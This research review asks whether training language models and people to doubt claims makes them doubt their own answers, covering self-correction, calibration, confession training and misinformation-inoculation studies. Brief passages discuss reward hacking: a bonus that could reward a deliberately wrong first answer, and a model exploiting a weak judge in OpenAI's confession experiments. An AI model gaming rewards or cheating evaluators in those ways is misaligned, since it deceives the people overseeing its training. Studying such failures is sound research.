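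The training also helped models recover from planted errors. Chen and colleagues gave a model the beginning of a worked solution in which GPT-4.1 had inserted mistakes. The versions trained to judge went on to reach a right answer significantly more often than the versions trained to solve. They had judged finished solutions during training, so the habit of checking extended to work in progress. But those training solutions were the model's own, so this is not a case of learning from others' errors.

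*LLaVA-Critic-R1* (2025) offers some evidence that skill at criticism can help a model judge its own answers, even without a separate reward for self-assessment. It reports that a model that answers questions about images, trained specifically as a critic, got its best results when it chose among several of its own answers. A second version, which gave better answers but was a weaker critic, gained less from choosing this way. Choosing among answers is easier than reviewing one, however, because the model only has to rank them and some may be right. A model reviewing a single answer must decide whether it is good enough, with nothing to compare it with.

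When developers reward self-assessment, the standard has to come from outside the model. *RLVP* (2026) tried using a model's criticism of itself as the reward. The critic almost never detected some kinds of violation, such as overwriting a file without reading it first. Even where it caught every violation, it also raised false alarms about 6% of the time, which made it useless as a reward. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of many such experiments, found that large-scale training on self-generated rewards collapses without an external check, but that a small amount of external verification recovers most of the loss. DeepSeek used the mathematicians' scores as that check at first, and had replaced them with the verifier's automatic labels by the last two rounds of training.

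## What training does make a model doubt its own answers?

Models learn to correct their own answers when they practise on mistakes they have just made and the training rewards the correction. Practising on mistakes inserted by researchers works much less well, even when these are in the model's own reasoning and closely resemble its own mistakes. Models can also learn to say how likely they are to be right, or to admit afterwards that they broke an instruction. These skills carry over to new subjects better than to new ways of expressing doubt.

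All of these methods train self-skepticism directly, so their results suggest how much to expect from training that doesn't. If training a model on errors planted in its own turn barely helps with the errors it makes naturally, training it on users' errors probably helps even less.

### The starting point in 2023

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, had models answer a question, review the answer, and answer again with the review in context. Nobody told the models whether their answers were right. The table shows accuracy on grade-school word problems and commonsense questions before and after two rounds of review.

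| Model | Word problems, before | After | Commonsense, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.9% | 74.7% | 75.8% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4 | 95.5% | 89.0% | 82.0% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 91.5% | 90.0% | 84.0% | 83.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 62.0% | 36.5% | 64.0% | 36.5% |

GPT-4 Turbo's scores fell by two or three questions out of 200, which could be chance, but no model improved. Rewording the request for a review changed how far scores fell but did not raise them.

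Earlier papers had reported large improvements from self-correction because they used the correct answers to decide when a model should stop revising. With that help, GPT-3.5 rose from 75.8% to 89.7% on the commonsense questions. Those questions have five options, so a model that guessed at random among the other four, without repeats, would fix half its errors in two tries and reach about 88%. Nearly all of this gain could therefore have come from telling the model which answers were wrong.

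Later findings were more positive. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, a 2024 survey, concluded that large-scale fine-tuning enables self-correction, and *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) found that self-correction methods can improve accuracy. How well a model corrects itself depends heavily on the kind of training.

### Practice on inserted mistakes

A self-driving system trained only on perfect driving may slowly drift out of its lane because it has never learned to recover. Engineers have dealt with this by shifting the camera view during training and teaching the system to steer back. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) tried the same idea on written reasoning in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*.

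They began with correct worked solutions. One solution, to 1234 × 5678, contains the step "Add 9872 + 86380 to get 96252". Before this step they inserted the same sum with the wrong result, 106252, followed by the words "Ah! I made a mistake". They then trained the model to produce those words and the correct step. The model could read the wrong step, but they left that step out of the scoring so that the model would not learn to make the mistake. A fifth of the training solutions contained between one and four such mistakes at random places.

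The researchers trained small Qwen, Gemma and Llama models (1 to 1.5 billion parameters) on four-digit multiplication and 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles. They chose Sudoku because checking a move is much easier than finding one. For each model and task, they also trained a comparison model on clean solutions only.

To make the artificial mistakes realistic, the researchers imitated errors that cleanly trained models made in multiplication, such as missed carries and single wrong digits. To check the result, they collected 100 faulty solutions from each comparison model and generated 10,000 artificial mistakes for each step that had gone wrong. For over 95% of the solutions, these included the exact error the model had made.

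Even so, the training raised accuracy on multiplication by less than 5 points. On Sudoku, it raised accuracy by roughly 10 points for Qwen and Llama but did not improve it for Gemma.

A second test shows why. Wu, Kapur and colleagues cut solutions off right after the first error and let the trained model continue. Qwen detected the error in 94% of the Sudoku puzzles when it was artificial, but in only 8% when the comparison model had made it. Gemma's detection rate on multiplication fell from 83% to 20%. The comparison model was a close relative of the tested model, so its errors only approximate the tested model's own.

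Good coverage of error types probably failed to help because the artificial errors occurred in different places from the model's natural ones. In training, the artificial errors landed on random steps, most of which a capable model would have got right, so it could notice an error by redoing the step and getting a different number. A natural error occurs where the model's own calculation goes wrong, so redoing the step may well give the same wrong number.

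This explanation fits multiplication better than Sudoku, where a model can check a move against the rules without working it out again. But the researchers measured coverage only for multiplication, so their artificial Sudoku errors may have been less realistic.

The most striking failures came after the model had noticed an error. On natural errors in multiplication, Qwen announced a mistake 78% of the time but corrected it only 40% of the time. It often wrote "Ah! I made a mistake" and then repeated the wrong step. The paper says models almost always repeated the wrong step when they noticed an error without fixing it. But its count for Qwen, a quarter of all uncorrected errors, implies that this happened in about 40% of such cases. Wu, Kapur and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to check a step without learning to use the result.

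Tsui's fine-tuning on 5,306 reasoning traces looked more successful, but Tsui tested it on planted errors, which Qwen also handled well here.

### Practice on the model's own attempts

Wu, Kapur and colleagues think their result partly explains why reinforcement learning works better, although they didn't train any models that way. The best evidence that it works better comes from an older paper, *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024), which compared several kinds of training on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. The model answered a competition mathematics problem, was told there might be an error in its solution, and answered again. It received the same message whether or not its solution was right.

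They first tried two kinds of imitation. In one, they trained the model on cases where it had corrected a wrong answer. In the other, they paired its wrong answers with right answers to the same problems, as if the model had revised one into the other. Their own method, SCoRe, uses reinforcement learning. The last three columns of the table are calculated from their figures, and d′ measures discrimination as before.

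| Training | First answer right | Second answer right | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 9.7% | 30.0% | −0.78 |
| Imitating successful revisions | 55.4% | 41.2% | 12.1% | 35.4% | −0.79 |
| Imitating paired answers | 52.4% | 54.2% | 11.3% | 6.9% | 0.28 |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 14.5% | 2.3% | 0.93 |

Training the model to imitate only successful revisions taught it to change its answers whether or not they were wrong. Adding examples in which a right answer stayed right could make the model keep its answers even when they were wrong. With those examples, the version trained on paired answers scored 55.0% before and after revision, and it corrected no wrong answers and made no right ones wrong.

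The paired answers used for imitation also go out of date. As the model trained on them, it got better at repairing stored answers from before the training but worse at repairing its current answers. Reinforcement learning avoids this because the model practises on answers it has just written.

Ordinary reinforcement learning has a different weakness. A model can earn full reward either by improving its answer on the second try or by getting it right the first time and leaving it alone. Both strategies do equally well on the training problems, and Kumar and colleagues found that the model learned the latter. Its two answers became equally accurate, and it rarely changed the first.

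SCoRe counters this in two stages. In the first, the model earns reward only for its second answer, and a penalty keeps its first answers close to those of the original model. It therefore can't succeed by improving its first answers, and has to learn to revise. In the second stage it earns reward for both answers, plus a bonus for progress. If r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then

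reward for the second answer = r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁)

where α is a positive number, ideally above 1. Repairing a wrong answer earns 1 + α, keeping a right one earns 1, failing twice earns nothing, and spoiling a right answer costs α.

The bonus could in principle reward a model for getting its first answer wrong on purpose. Counting the reward for the first answer too, two right answers earn 2 in total, while a wrong answer followed by a right one earns 1 + α, which is more if α is above 1. There is no sign of this on mathematics, where the accuracy of first answers rose from 52.6% to 60.0%.

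Before training, a second attempt lowered accuracy by 11.2 percentage points, and after SCoRe it raised accuracy by 4.4. Of this 15.6-point improvement, 14.4 points came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones and only 1.2 from correcting more wrong answers. The model had mainly learned when to leave an answer alone. It also corrected a larger share of its wrong answers, so it had not simply become less likely to change any answer. On programming problems, where Kumar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.0 Pro, most of the improvement came from correcting more wrong answers.

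Both stages seem to help, but the evidence for each is weak. Without the first stage, the gain from a second attempt was 2.2 points instead of 4.4, and without the bonus it was 2.6. On 500 problems, each difference is about ten answers.

A version trained to give only one answer, with no practice at revising, was surprisingly good at keeping its right answers. Its second attempts lowered accuracy by 2.4 points, compared with 11.2 before training. Perhaps a model that solves problems more reliably is also more likely to reach the same right answer twice.

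Self-correction also has to improve accuracy more than using the same computing to generate independent answers. Huang and colleagues found that three copies of GPT-3.5 debating for two rounds, nine responses in all, scored 83.0% on word problems, while a majority vote over nine independent answers scored 88.2%. SCoRe did better in a similar comparison. With 32 responses per problem, voting raised accuracy by 7.4 points when all the answers were independent and by 10.5 points when half the budget went to revisions.

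Nam and colleagues trained a model by reinforcement learning with errors planted in earlier turns, which brought little or no gain on natural errors. SCoRe's results suggest that the source of the errors was part of the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself. But SCoRe's model was always warned that its answer might be wrong, so the results don't show whether it would start checking without a warning.

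### Recovery in thinking models

Reasoning models now do much of this revision within a single reply. In *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026) compared these "thinking" models with "instruct" models from the same families, which have ordinary training in following instructions. The 15 models were open-weight and had 3 to 9 billion parameters. GPT-4o marked which of 15,282 responses contained a failure, such as an invalid inference or a factual error.

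The recovery rate is the share of responses with at least one such failure that still reached the right answer.

| Test | Thinking models | Instruct models |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 40.8% | 17.8% |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge in 14 fields) | 16.8% | 6.3% |
| LogiQA2 (logic) | 11.1% | 24.5% |
| VisualPuzzles | 23.0% | 8.4% |
| MathVista (mathematics with images) | 45.9% | 47.5% |
| MMMU (knowledge with images) | 32.9% | 33.8% |

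Nyandwi and colleagues attribute the reversal on LogiQA2 to questions that reward quick recognition of a logical pattern. Guessing may explain it instead. The list of failures includes the "lucky guess", a right answer reached by wrong reasoning, and every lucky guess counts as a recovery. LogiQA2 has four options per question, so the instruct models' 24.5% is about what guessing would produce. The result on MATH-500 is better evidence of real recovery because a model can't easily guess the answer to a mathematics problem with no answer options.

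The thinking models also expressed uncertainty more often, in 25% to 85% of their responses depending on the test, compared with 4% to 28% for the others. Responses that expressed doubt were correct 14 to 16 percentage points less often, but difficult questions could cause both the doubt and the errors. To control for difficulty, the researchers had Qwen3 4B attempt each of 250 mathematics problems eight times and compared attempts at the same problem. In the thinking version, expressions of doubt made no difference to accuracy, but attempts in which the model revised a step were correct 27 points more often than those in which it did not. In the instruct version, attempts with a revision were correct 8 points more often.

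Words of doubt are therefore a poor measure of self-skepticism, as Qwen's "Ah! I made a mistake" also showed. Confidence that matched the quality of the reasoning was a much better sign. Among the text-only models, responses with such confidence were right 99.6% of the time and other responses 20.0%, and thinking models were no more likely to produce them. The accuracy gap is probably inflated because GPT-4o had the correct answer when it judged whether the confidence was appropriate.

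### Learning to state confidence

A model that can't correct an answer can still warn that the answer may be wrong. Its confidence should be calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. The model should also give its right answers more confidence than its wrong ones, because a model that is right 70% of the time could be calibrated just by giving every answer 70% confidence.

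Anthropic's *Language models (mostly) know what they know*, from 2022, reports training models to predict whether they know the answer to a question before they propose one. The models predicted this well, and the skill partly generalised to new kinds of task, but their estimates on those tasks were poorly calibrated.

In *LaMsS*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) added ten special tokens, representing levels of doubt, to the vocabulary of Qwen2 7B and trained it to write one after every ordinary token. The level was higher for words to which the original model had assigned a lower probability. After "The capital of", the word "France" had a probability of about 1 in 500 and received level 2, while "pigeon", at about 1 in 10,000, received level 4. An unusual word can therefore receive a high level of doubt even when it is true. The researchers then trained the model to answer "Sure" or "Unsure"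 when asked whether it had answered a question accurately.

They measured accuracy only on the questions the model answered. On a fact-checking test it reached 91.6%, compared with 73.3% for an earlier method that teaches models to decline questions. On MMLU, both methods scored about 69%. The doubt tokens account for only part of the method's performance. On unfamiliar MMLU subjects, they separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.54, close to chance, while the follow-up question reached 0.72. The results for open-ended questions are unreliable because two data sets have identical figures on two of the three measures, probably because of a copying error.

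Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Improving Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Language Models*, ran the most useful experiment for judging transfer. They had GPT-4.1 mini answer each question several times and measured how often its answers agreed. They then fine-tuned the model to state a confidence score based on how often answers with that level of agreement were correct. They also trained a second skill, choosing which of two questions the model was more likely to answer correctly.

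On new word problems, the AUROC of the model's stated confidence rose from 0.53 to 0.76, and the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 0.75 to 0.04. Its accuracy hardly changed, so it had learned to judge its own answers better without getting better at mathematics. The next table shows the same AUROC for three subjects left out of training.

| Skill trained | Common misconceptions | Medicine | Law |
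|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| Stating confidence | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Comparing two questions | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| Both | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.66 |

Training the model to compare questions did not improve the confidence it stated for single answers. Training it to state confidence for single answers helped almost as little with comparing questions, with a significant improvement on only one of six measures. Both skills seem to depend on knowing how likely the model is to be right, but the model learned them separately.

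Training on both skills, stating confidence and comparing questions, gave the best results on new subjects. This suggests that practising doubt in more than one form makes each form more general, though it doesn't show transfer to an untrained skill, since the model had practised both. Llama 3.1 70B was a partial exception. It stated its confidence better after training on both skills, but it compared questions no better than after training on comparison alone.

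If two ways of reporting doubt about one's own answers don't transfer to each other, doubting users seems even less likely to transfer to doubting oneself. The result also suggests training both together instead of relying on one to produce the other.

Training a model to base its confidence on how consistent its answers are has the same limit as rechecking, because a model that repeats a misconception every time will learn to state it confidently.

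### Confessing afterwards

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to train a model to report its own faults. After the model answers, a system message prompts it to write a confession, in which it lists the instructions its answer should have followed, says whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and that score never affects the reward for the answer, so the model loses no reward by admitting a fault.

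In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model labelled its sentences "(12)" and "(18)" but did not get the lengths right. In its confession, it reported that it had not met this requirement.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way, on a fairly small scale, and tested it on material unlike the training data. The tests tempted the model to scheme, cheat on tasks, break instructions or make up facts. On average, the model both broke an instruction and failed to confess it 4.4% of the time. That figure depends on how often the model misbehaved as well as on how honest it was. It would mean the model failed to confess about 9% of its violations if it broke instructions in half of the cases, and 44% if it broke them in a tenth.

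Stronger support for the idea comes from an experiment in which OpenAI deliberately trained a model with a weak judge that it could fool. The model's answers got worse as it learned to exploit the judge, but its confessions became more accurate, even though the same judge scored them. Telling the truth about cheating was evidently an easier way to earn the reward than inventing a convincing lie.

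The honesty that models learned from confession training generalised to several kinds of misconduct, but almost all of the missed confessions occurred when the instructions were ambiguous or the model had not realised it had made a mistake. Confession training therefore does little about natural errors, because the model usually hasn't noticed them.

### How often current models guess

Models released in 2026 differ enormously in how readily they admit ignorance. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) is a test of factual knowledge in fields such as law, health and software. It includes a "hallucination rate", which measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't have the right one:

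hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions declined)

Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's rate on an earlier version of the test had fallen from 92% to 51% with GPT-6 Astra. The two versions aren't directly comparable, because the newer one leaves out questions that had become too easy.

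A low rate doesn't prove good judgement, since a model that declined every question would score 0%. The test's overall score helps because it adds a point for each right answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer, on a scale from −100 to 100. With a as the share of right answers and h as the hallucination rate,

score = 100 × [a − h(1 − a)]

which makes it possible to work out figures that Artificial Analysis doesn't state in its summary. These have "about" or "at most" in front of them in the table.

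| Model | Right answers | Hallucination rate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | at most 48% | 4% | at most 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | about 59% | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | about 69% | 46 |

Claude Fable 5.1 gives the most correct answers, but it usually guesses when it lacks the answer. Argon almost never guesses, but it gives far fewer correct answers, either because it has learned less or because it withholds answers that would have been right. Carbon has the best balance of the three. Developers can evidently produce very different levels of caution in highly capable models, though these scores don't show which part of training causes the difference.

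### Does self-doubt carry over to users' claims?

Skepticism might also transfer in the other direction, from a model's own answers to the work of others. Kumar and colleagues provide some evidence of this, because they tested their programming models both on the models' own programs and on faulty programs written by a different model, PaLM 2.

| Training | PaLM 2's faulty programs repaired | Own programs, gain from a second attempt |
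|---|---|---|
| None | 47.3% | +3.0 points |
| Imitating paired answers | 59.8% | −1.8 points |
| SCoRe | 60.6% | +12.2 points |

SCoRe trained a model to revise its own programs, and the model also became much better at repairing programs written by another model, PaLM 2. Imitation training helped just as much with PaLM 2's programs but not with the model's own. So the model could get better at repairing a fixed set of another model's errors without learning to correct itself, while practice on its own fresh errors improved both skills. Chen and colleagues found a similar asymmetry when they trained models to judge their own solutions. The pattern isn't universal, because Tsui's fine-tuned Llama got worse at correcting users' errors on two of three sets of questions.

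Repairing a program is also easier in one respect than dealing with a mistaken user, because the program is already known to be faulty and nobody insists that it is right. Training a model to doubt itself could even make it more sycophantic. Training that lowered the model's confidence in all its answers, right or wrong, would narrow the gap that Yao and colleagues measured between its preferred answer and the alternative. The model would then give in more often to mistaken users. Training that lowered its confidence mainly in wrong answers would help it accept correction when it is wrong.

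Steyvers and colleagues achieved something like the second result in their models' stated confidence, but no user disagreed with the models in their tests. The training may also have changed only the number a model reports, not how firmly it holds the answer.

LaMsS comes closest to applying the same form of doubt to inputs and outputs, because the model attaches doubt tokens to the words of a prompt as well as to its own. Wu, Wang and colleagues give examples of this for prompts, such as "the capital of pigeon", but their measured results are about the model's answers. Even a good result on prompts would not show transfer, because the training covered all text from the start.

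In Anthropic's 2022 work, a model's estimate of its own knowledge rose appropriately when the prompt contained a relevant source or a hint toward the solution. A misleading source might also raise the estimate, making the model more confident when it most needed to check what it had read.

Researchers could measure the reverse transfer by asking models like these and the original models they came from the same questions, then raising both correct and mistaken objections to their answers.

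## Do people who learn to distrust others' claims also doubt their own?

No experiment appears to have trained people to evaluate others' claims and then measured how critically they examine their own. Related studies suggest that this skill would not transfer easily. People can often find the fault in their own argument when they think someone else wrote it, but they seldom look for it otherwise. Reading about a bias rarely makes them see it in themselves. Training people to spot misinformation often makes them doubt true news as well as false news, and researchers disagree about whether it also helps them tell the two apart.

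### One's own argument in someone else's name

Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2015), in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, tricked people into judging their own arguments. They gave 237 people in the United States five logic problems online. For each, participants chose one of five conclusions and explained their choice. They then saw each problem again, with a reminder of their own answer and a different answer and argument supposedly from another participant, and could change their minds. The other answer was right if theirs had been wrong, and a common mistake if theirs had been right.

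On one problem, the researchers swapped the two, so the reminder showed an answer the participant had not given, and the participant's real answer and argument appeared as someone else's. When the researchers later described the trick, 53% of participants said they had noticed it. The rest had rejected their own argument 56% of the time, keeping the answer falsely attributed to them. They rejected 66% of their arguments for wrong answers and 41% for right ones, so they had some ability to tell good arguments from bad.

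A second experiment, with 174 new participants, also measured how critical people are while they produce an argument. Participants gave a quick, intuitive answer, then had to justify it and could change it. The same trick as before followed. The table covers those who didn't notice the switch. The d′ column uses the earlier discrimination formula, with abandoned wrong answers as H and abandoned right answers as F.

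| Task | Wrong answers abandoned | Right answers abandoned | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justifying one's own answer | 20% | 24% | −0.1 |
| Judging one's own argument as someone else's | 69% | 43% | 0.7 |

People didn't distinguish good arguments from bad ones while justifying their answers, but they did so moderately well when they thought the argument was another person's. The difference therefore isn't just a lower threshold for changing an answer.

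Accuracy among these participants rose from 43% after they justified their answers to 64% after the switch, but this rise is less impressive than it looks because the researchers attributed the right answer to everyone who had been wrong. If every participant had kept the attributed answer without reading anything, 57% would have been right. The switch also gave participants a second answer to compare with their own, and one of the two was always right. Some of the improvement in discrimination may come from that comparison rather than from the change of author.

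Part of the result also seems to come from people favouring whatever answer is presented as their own. In 43% of the cases where participants had been right, they rejected their own good argument in favour of a wrong answer that had been falsely attributed to them. *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information* reports the same pattern with estimates of life expectancy. Participants gave more weight to an arbitrary estimate presented as their own than to their real estimate presented as advice.

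Discover's magazine article about the experiments, *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, points out that the people who noticed the trick tended to have done well on the problems. The others may have paid little attention, which could explain why they missed the switch but doesn't fully explain their lenience toward their own answers. Among all participants in the second experiment, including those who noticed the switch, people justifying their answers abandoned 17% of wrong ones and 13% of right ones, a difference small enough to be chance.

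### Disagreement as the trigger

Trouche and colleagues propose that people examine an argument carefully when they disagree with its conclusion and superficially when they agree, whoever wrote it. People nearly always agree with the conclusions of their own arguments, so they examine those arguments superficially. The switch removed that agreement by giving participants a different answer to defend.

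Mercier and Sperber (2019) describe an experiment that fits this account. People read equally strong arguments from highly trusted or highly distrusted sources, and the source did not seem to affect how they evaluated the arguments. If disagreement is what makes people check claims, teaching them to distrust certain sources would do little to make them check their own beliefs, because they would still agree with those beliefs.

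The evidence for this effect of agreement is disputed, however. Trouche and colleagues rely partly on older studies in which people were worse at telling valid from invalid arguments when they believed the conclusion. *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (Trippas, Kellen and colleagues, 2018) discusses a signal-detection analysis suggesting that this difference may be an artifact of how researchers measured it. People may accept believable conclusions more readily without being any worse at judging the arguments for them.

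Mercier and Sperber, in *Why do humans reason?*, argue that this asymmetry exists because reasoning evolved for persuading others and evaluating their arguments. On this view, laziness about one's own arguments can be efficient. A speaker who opens with a weak argument saves the effort of finding the best one, and if the listener objects, the objection shows what needs improving. A listener who accepts a bad argument may end up with a false belief, so listeners benefit from being strict with other people's reasons.

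Evans (2011), in *Reasoning is for thinking, not just for arguing*, accepts that people often construct arguments for answers they reached by intuition, and that reasoning may have evolved mainly for argument. But he objects that people have since come to use it to reflect privately and weigh the consequences of decisions. This makes the original function a poor guide to what people can learn. If people already reason this way, training might well make them better critics of their own ideas.

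The experiments can't show which of these views is right, and their results don't require an evolutionary explanation. Disagreement is evidence that somebody has made a mistake, so a person who wanted to save effort would check arguments mainly when people disagreed, and would behave much like Trouche and colleagues' participants.

### Seeing bias in other people

People also tend to think that biases affect others more than themselves. In *The Bias Blind Spot*, Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002) gave 24 Stanford students descriptions of eight biases, such as taking credit for success while blaming failure on circumstances. The students' mean rating of their own susceptibility was 5.31 on a nine-point scale, compared with 6.75 for the average American. Another class of students rated themselves at 5.05 and their classmates at 5.85.

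The gap disappeared for failings that people can observe in themselves, such as procrastination and fear of public speaking. The students rated themselves slightly worse than their classmates on these, though the difference could be due to chance. Self-flattery therefore can't be the whole explanation. Pronin (2007), in *Perception and misperception of bias in human judgment*, adds that people judge their own bias largely by introspection, which works poorly because bias usually operates unconsciously. They are also convinced that they see the world as it is, so they assume anyone who sees it differently is biased.

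In the original experiments, telling people about a bias did little to help them see it in themselves. Pronin, Lin and Ross asked 91 students to compare themselves with other Stanford students on traits such as dependability and selfishness, and 79 rated themselves better than average overall. The students then read that 70% to 80% of people do this, and said how an objective measure would rate them. Only 19 of the 79 (24%) expected a less favourable rating than their own. Some of the others may have been right, since about half of any group can be better than its typical member. But if the 91 were typical of Stanford students, at least 33 or so of the 79 had overrated themselves, compared with the 19 who expected a less favourable rating.

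In another experiment, pairs of students took a test of social intelligence and received made-up scores, one high and one low. In 15 of the 20 pairs, the student with the high score thought the test was more valid than their partner did. After reading about this self-serving tendency, students in those pairs rated its influence on their partner's opinion at 4.30 out of 7 and on their own at 3.57. Their answers to a second, similar question showed no reliable difference, so this is weaker evidence than the surveys.

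Later work has confirmed the blind spot but has not shown that knowledge removes it. *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot* reports that Chandrashekar and colleagues replicated the effects in preregistered experiments in 2021, and that West and colleagues had earlier found the same gap for reasoning errors such as neglecting base rates. But the students had read only a short description of each bias. Longer training with feedback on their own mistakes might well work better.

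### Inoculation against misinformation

Psychologists have tested training in skepticism toward others' claims most extensively with news. Much of this training draws on inoculation theory, which holds that weakened examples of a misleading argument can build resistance to stronger ones, as a vaccine containing a weakened virus builds resistance to infection.

The best-known application is Bad News, a free browser game that over a million people have played. Players try to gain followers and credibility by spreading misinformation, and in doing so learn six techniques, including impersonating people, using emotional language and inventing conspiracies. In most evaluations, people rate the reliability of some headlines, play the game, and rate headlines again. They typically trust false headlines less afterward, which the game's developers took as evidence that the game works.

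But a player who had come to distrust everything would show the same change. *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) reanalysed five earlier studies of Bad News and a similar game, Go Viral!, using a method that separates discrimination from response bias, the general tendency to call headlines true or false. The games made people more inclined to call any headline false, and they did not improve discrimination when the true and false headlines were comparable.

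Modirrousta-Galian and Higham warn that this result could have two explanations. Players may have demanded more evidence before believing a headline, or they may have kept the same standard while the games made all news look less believable. Either change would make people reject more true news.

*Mixed News about the Bad News Game* (Graham, Skov and colleagues, 2023) reports versions of one experiment run by four teams of students. The 353 participants rated 24 false and 8 true tweets before and after playing either Bad News or Tetris. Among those who played Bad News, belief in false tweets fell by 0.58 standard deviations and belief in true tweets by 0.51. Their ability to tell true tweets from false ones did not improve, and a Bayesian test favoured no effect over an improvement by about eight to one.

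Losing trust in true news matters more when most news is true. If someone reads 90 true headlines and 10 false ones, and training makes them 10 percentage points less likely to believe each kind, they will reject one more false headline and nine more true ones. People may not need to become more skeptical of news. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Belief in & interventions against misinformation*, compiled 303 results from 40 countries and found that people already distinguish true from false news well. In 203 of the 303, they made more errors by doubting true news than by believing false news.

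Other common measures may have the same side effect. *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes, Aitken and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of fact-checking, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation on 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. People held fewer false beliefs but also became more skeptical. These methods differ from inoculation, so the result is better evidence about warnings in general than about the games.

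### The dispute over discrimination

Researchers who favour inoculation have replied with larger analyses. *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation* (Lu and colleagues, 2023) combined 42 studies and found that inoculation lowered the perceived credibility of false information by 0.36 standard deviations and raised that of true information by 0.20, as would be expected if people had become better at telling the two apart. But *Re-Examining the Bad News Game* (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham) notes that this analysis included many methods besides games. In the studies that both sides had analysed, the effects on true news were mostly negative.

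The most direct reply is *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025), which covers 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. Inoculation games and videos both made people better at telling misinformation from reliable information, and neither made people more suspicious in general.

In *Helping people spot misinformation*, an independent assessment of the dispute, Stafford finds this fairly persuasive but notes that all 33 experiments came from the same extended research group. If the group's false headlines had unrealistically clear signs of being false, players could learn to spot those signs without getting better at judging real news, and more experiments with the same flaw wouldn't correct it.

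*The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion* reaches the opposite conclusion from 30 experiments with 30,530 participants. Inoculation and media literacy training raised the threshold for believing news but did not improve discrimination between true and false news. Making people aware of their biases changed neither. Paying people improved discrimination without raising the threshold. Payment doesn't teach people to recognise false news, so they must have had some ability that they weren't using, much as Trouche and colleagues' participants did with their own arguments.

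Seabrooke and colleagues list 14 experiments on Bad News. In six, discrimination improved significantly in at least one comparison, but only one of those gains was larger than 0.2 standard deviations, the usual mark for a small effect. People doubted headlines more after playing in 10 of the 12 experiments with figures for response bias. Some of that increase may come from rating headlines twice. In one experiment, people who played Tetris also became more doubtful, though much less than people who played Bad News.

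The one larger gain came from a study of 1,002 people in India, who all saw the same set of headlines before the game and a different set after it. The second set may have been easier to judge, so Seabrooke and colleagues repeated the experiment with 150 Indian participants, half of whom saw the sets in the reverse order. They found no significant change in discrimination or response bias. Their test had only two true headlines in each set and too few participants to detect a very small gain.

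Bad News probably helps people tell true news from false only slightly, if at all. Seabrooke and colleagues suggest this is because it teaches people to recognise false news but gives them little practice in recognising true news. Some of the techniques it teaches people to look for are also unreliable surface cues, since reputable newspapers can be polarising too.

Practice with feedback might help. Leder, Schellinger and colleagues added exercises that told players whether their judgements were right (*Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions*). Players got better at discerning misinformation, although Seabrooke and colleagues consider the gain negligible.

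### From other people's claims to one's own

*Gamified inoculation reduces susceptibility to misinformation from political ingroups* (Traberg, Roozenbeek and van der Linden, 2024) comes closest to testing for transfer. It found that an inoculation game made people less susceptible to misinformation from news publishers on their own political side. This is encouraging, because people are probably least critical of claims that suit them. But the claims still came from other people, and nobody asked the participants to reconsider their own opinions.

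A version of Trouche and colleagues' second experiment could provide the missing measurement. Half the participants would first play Bad News, and the other half would play a game with the same material but no training in spotting falsehoods. If the training transferred, the Bad News group would abandon more wrong answers than the control group while justifying them, but no more right answers. If it only made people more doubtful in general, they would abandon more of both. If it affected only how they judged other people's claims, they would change their answers no more often than the control group until their own arguments appeared under someone else's name.

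The human findings are mainly useful for deciding what to measure in language models. People and models can both be more lenient toward what they take to be their own words, and training that concentrates on bad claims can make both reject good ones. These similarities don't show that the causes are the same. Tsui attributes the models' blind spot mainly to training on example replies that rarely include self-correction, whereas the explanations for people involve argument with others, introspection and the wish to think well of oneself. A single session of Bad News is also very little training compared with fine-tuning on thousands of examples, so even if skepticism clearly failed to transfer in people, it might still transfer in models.
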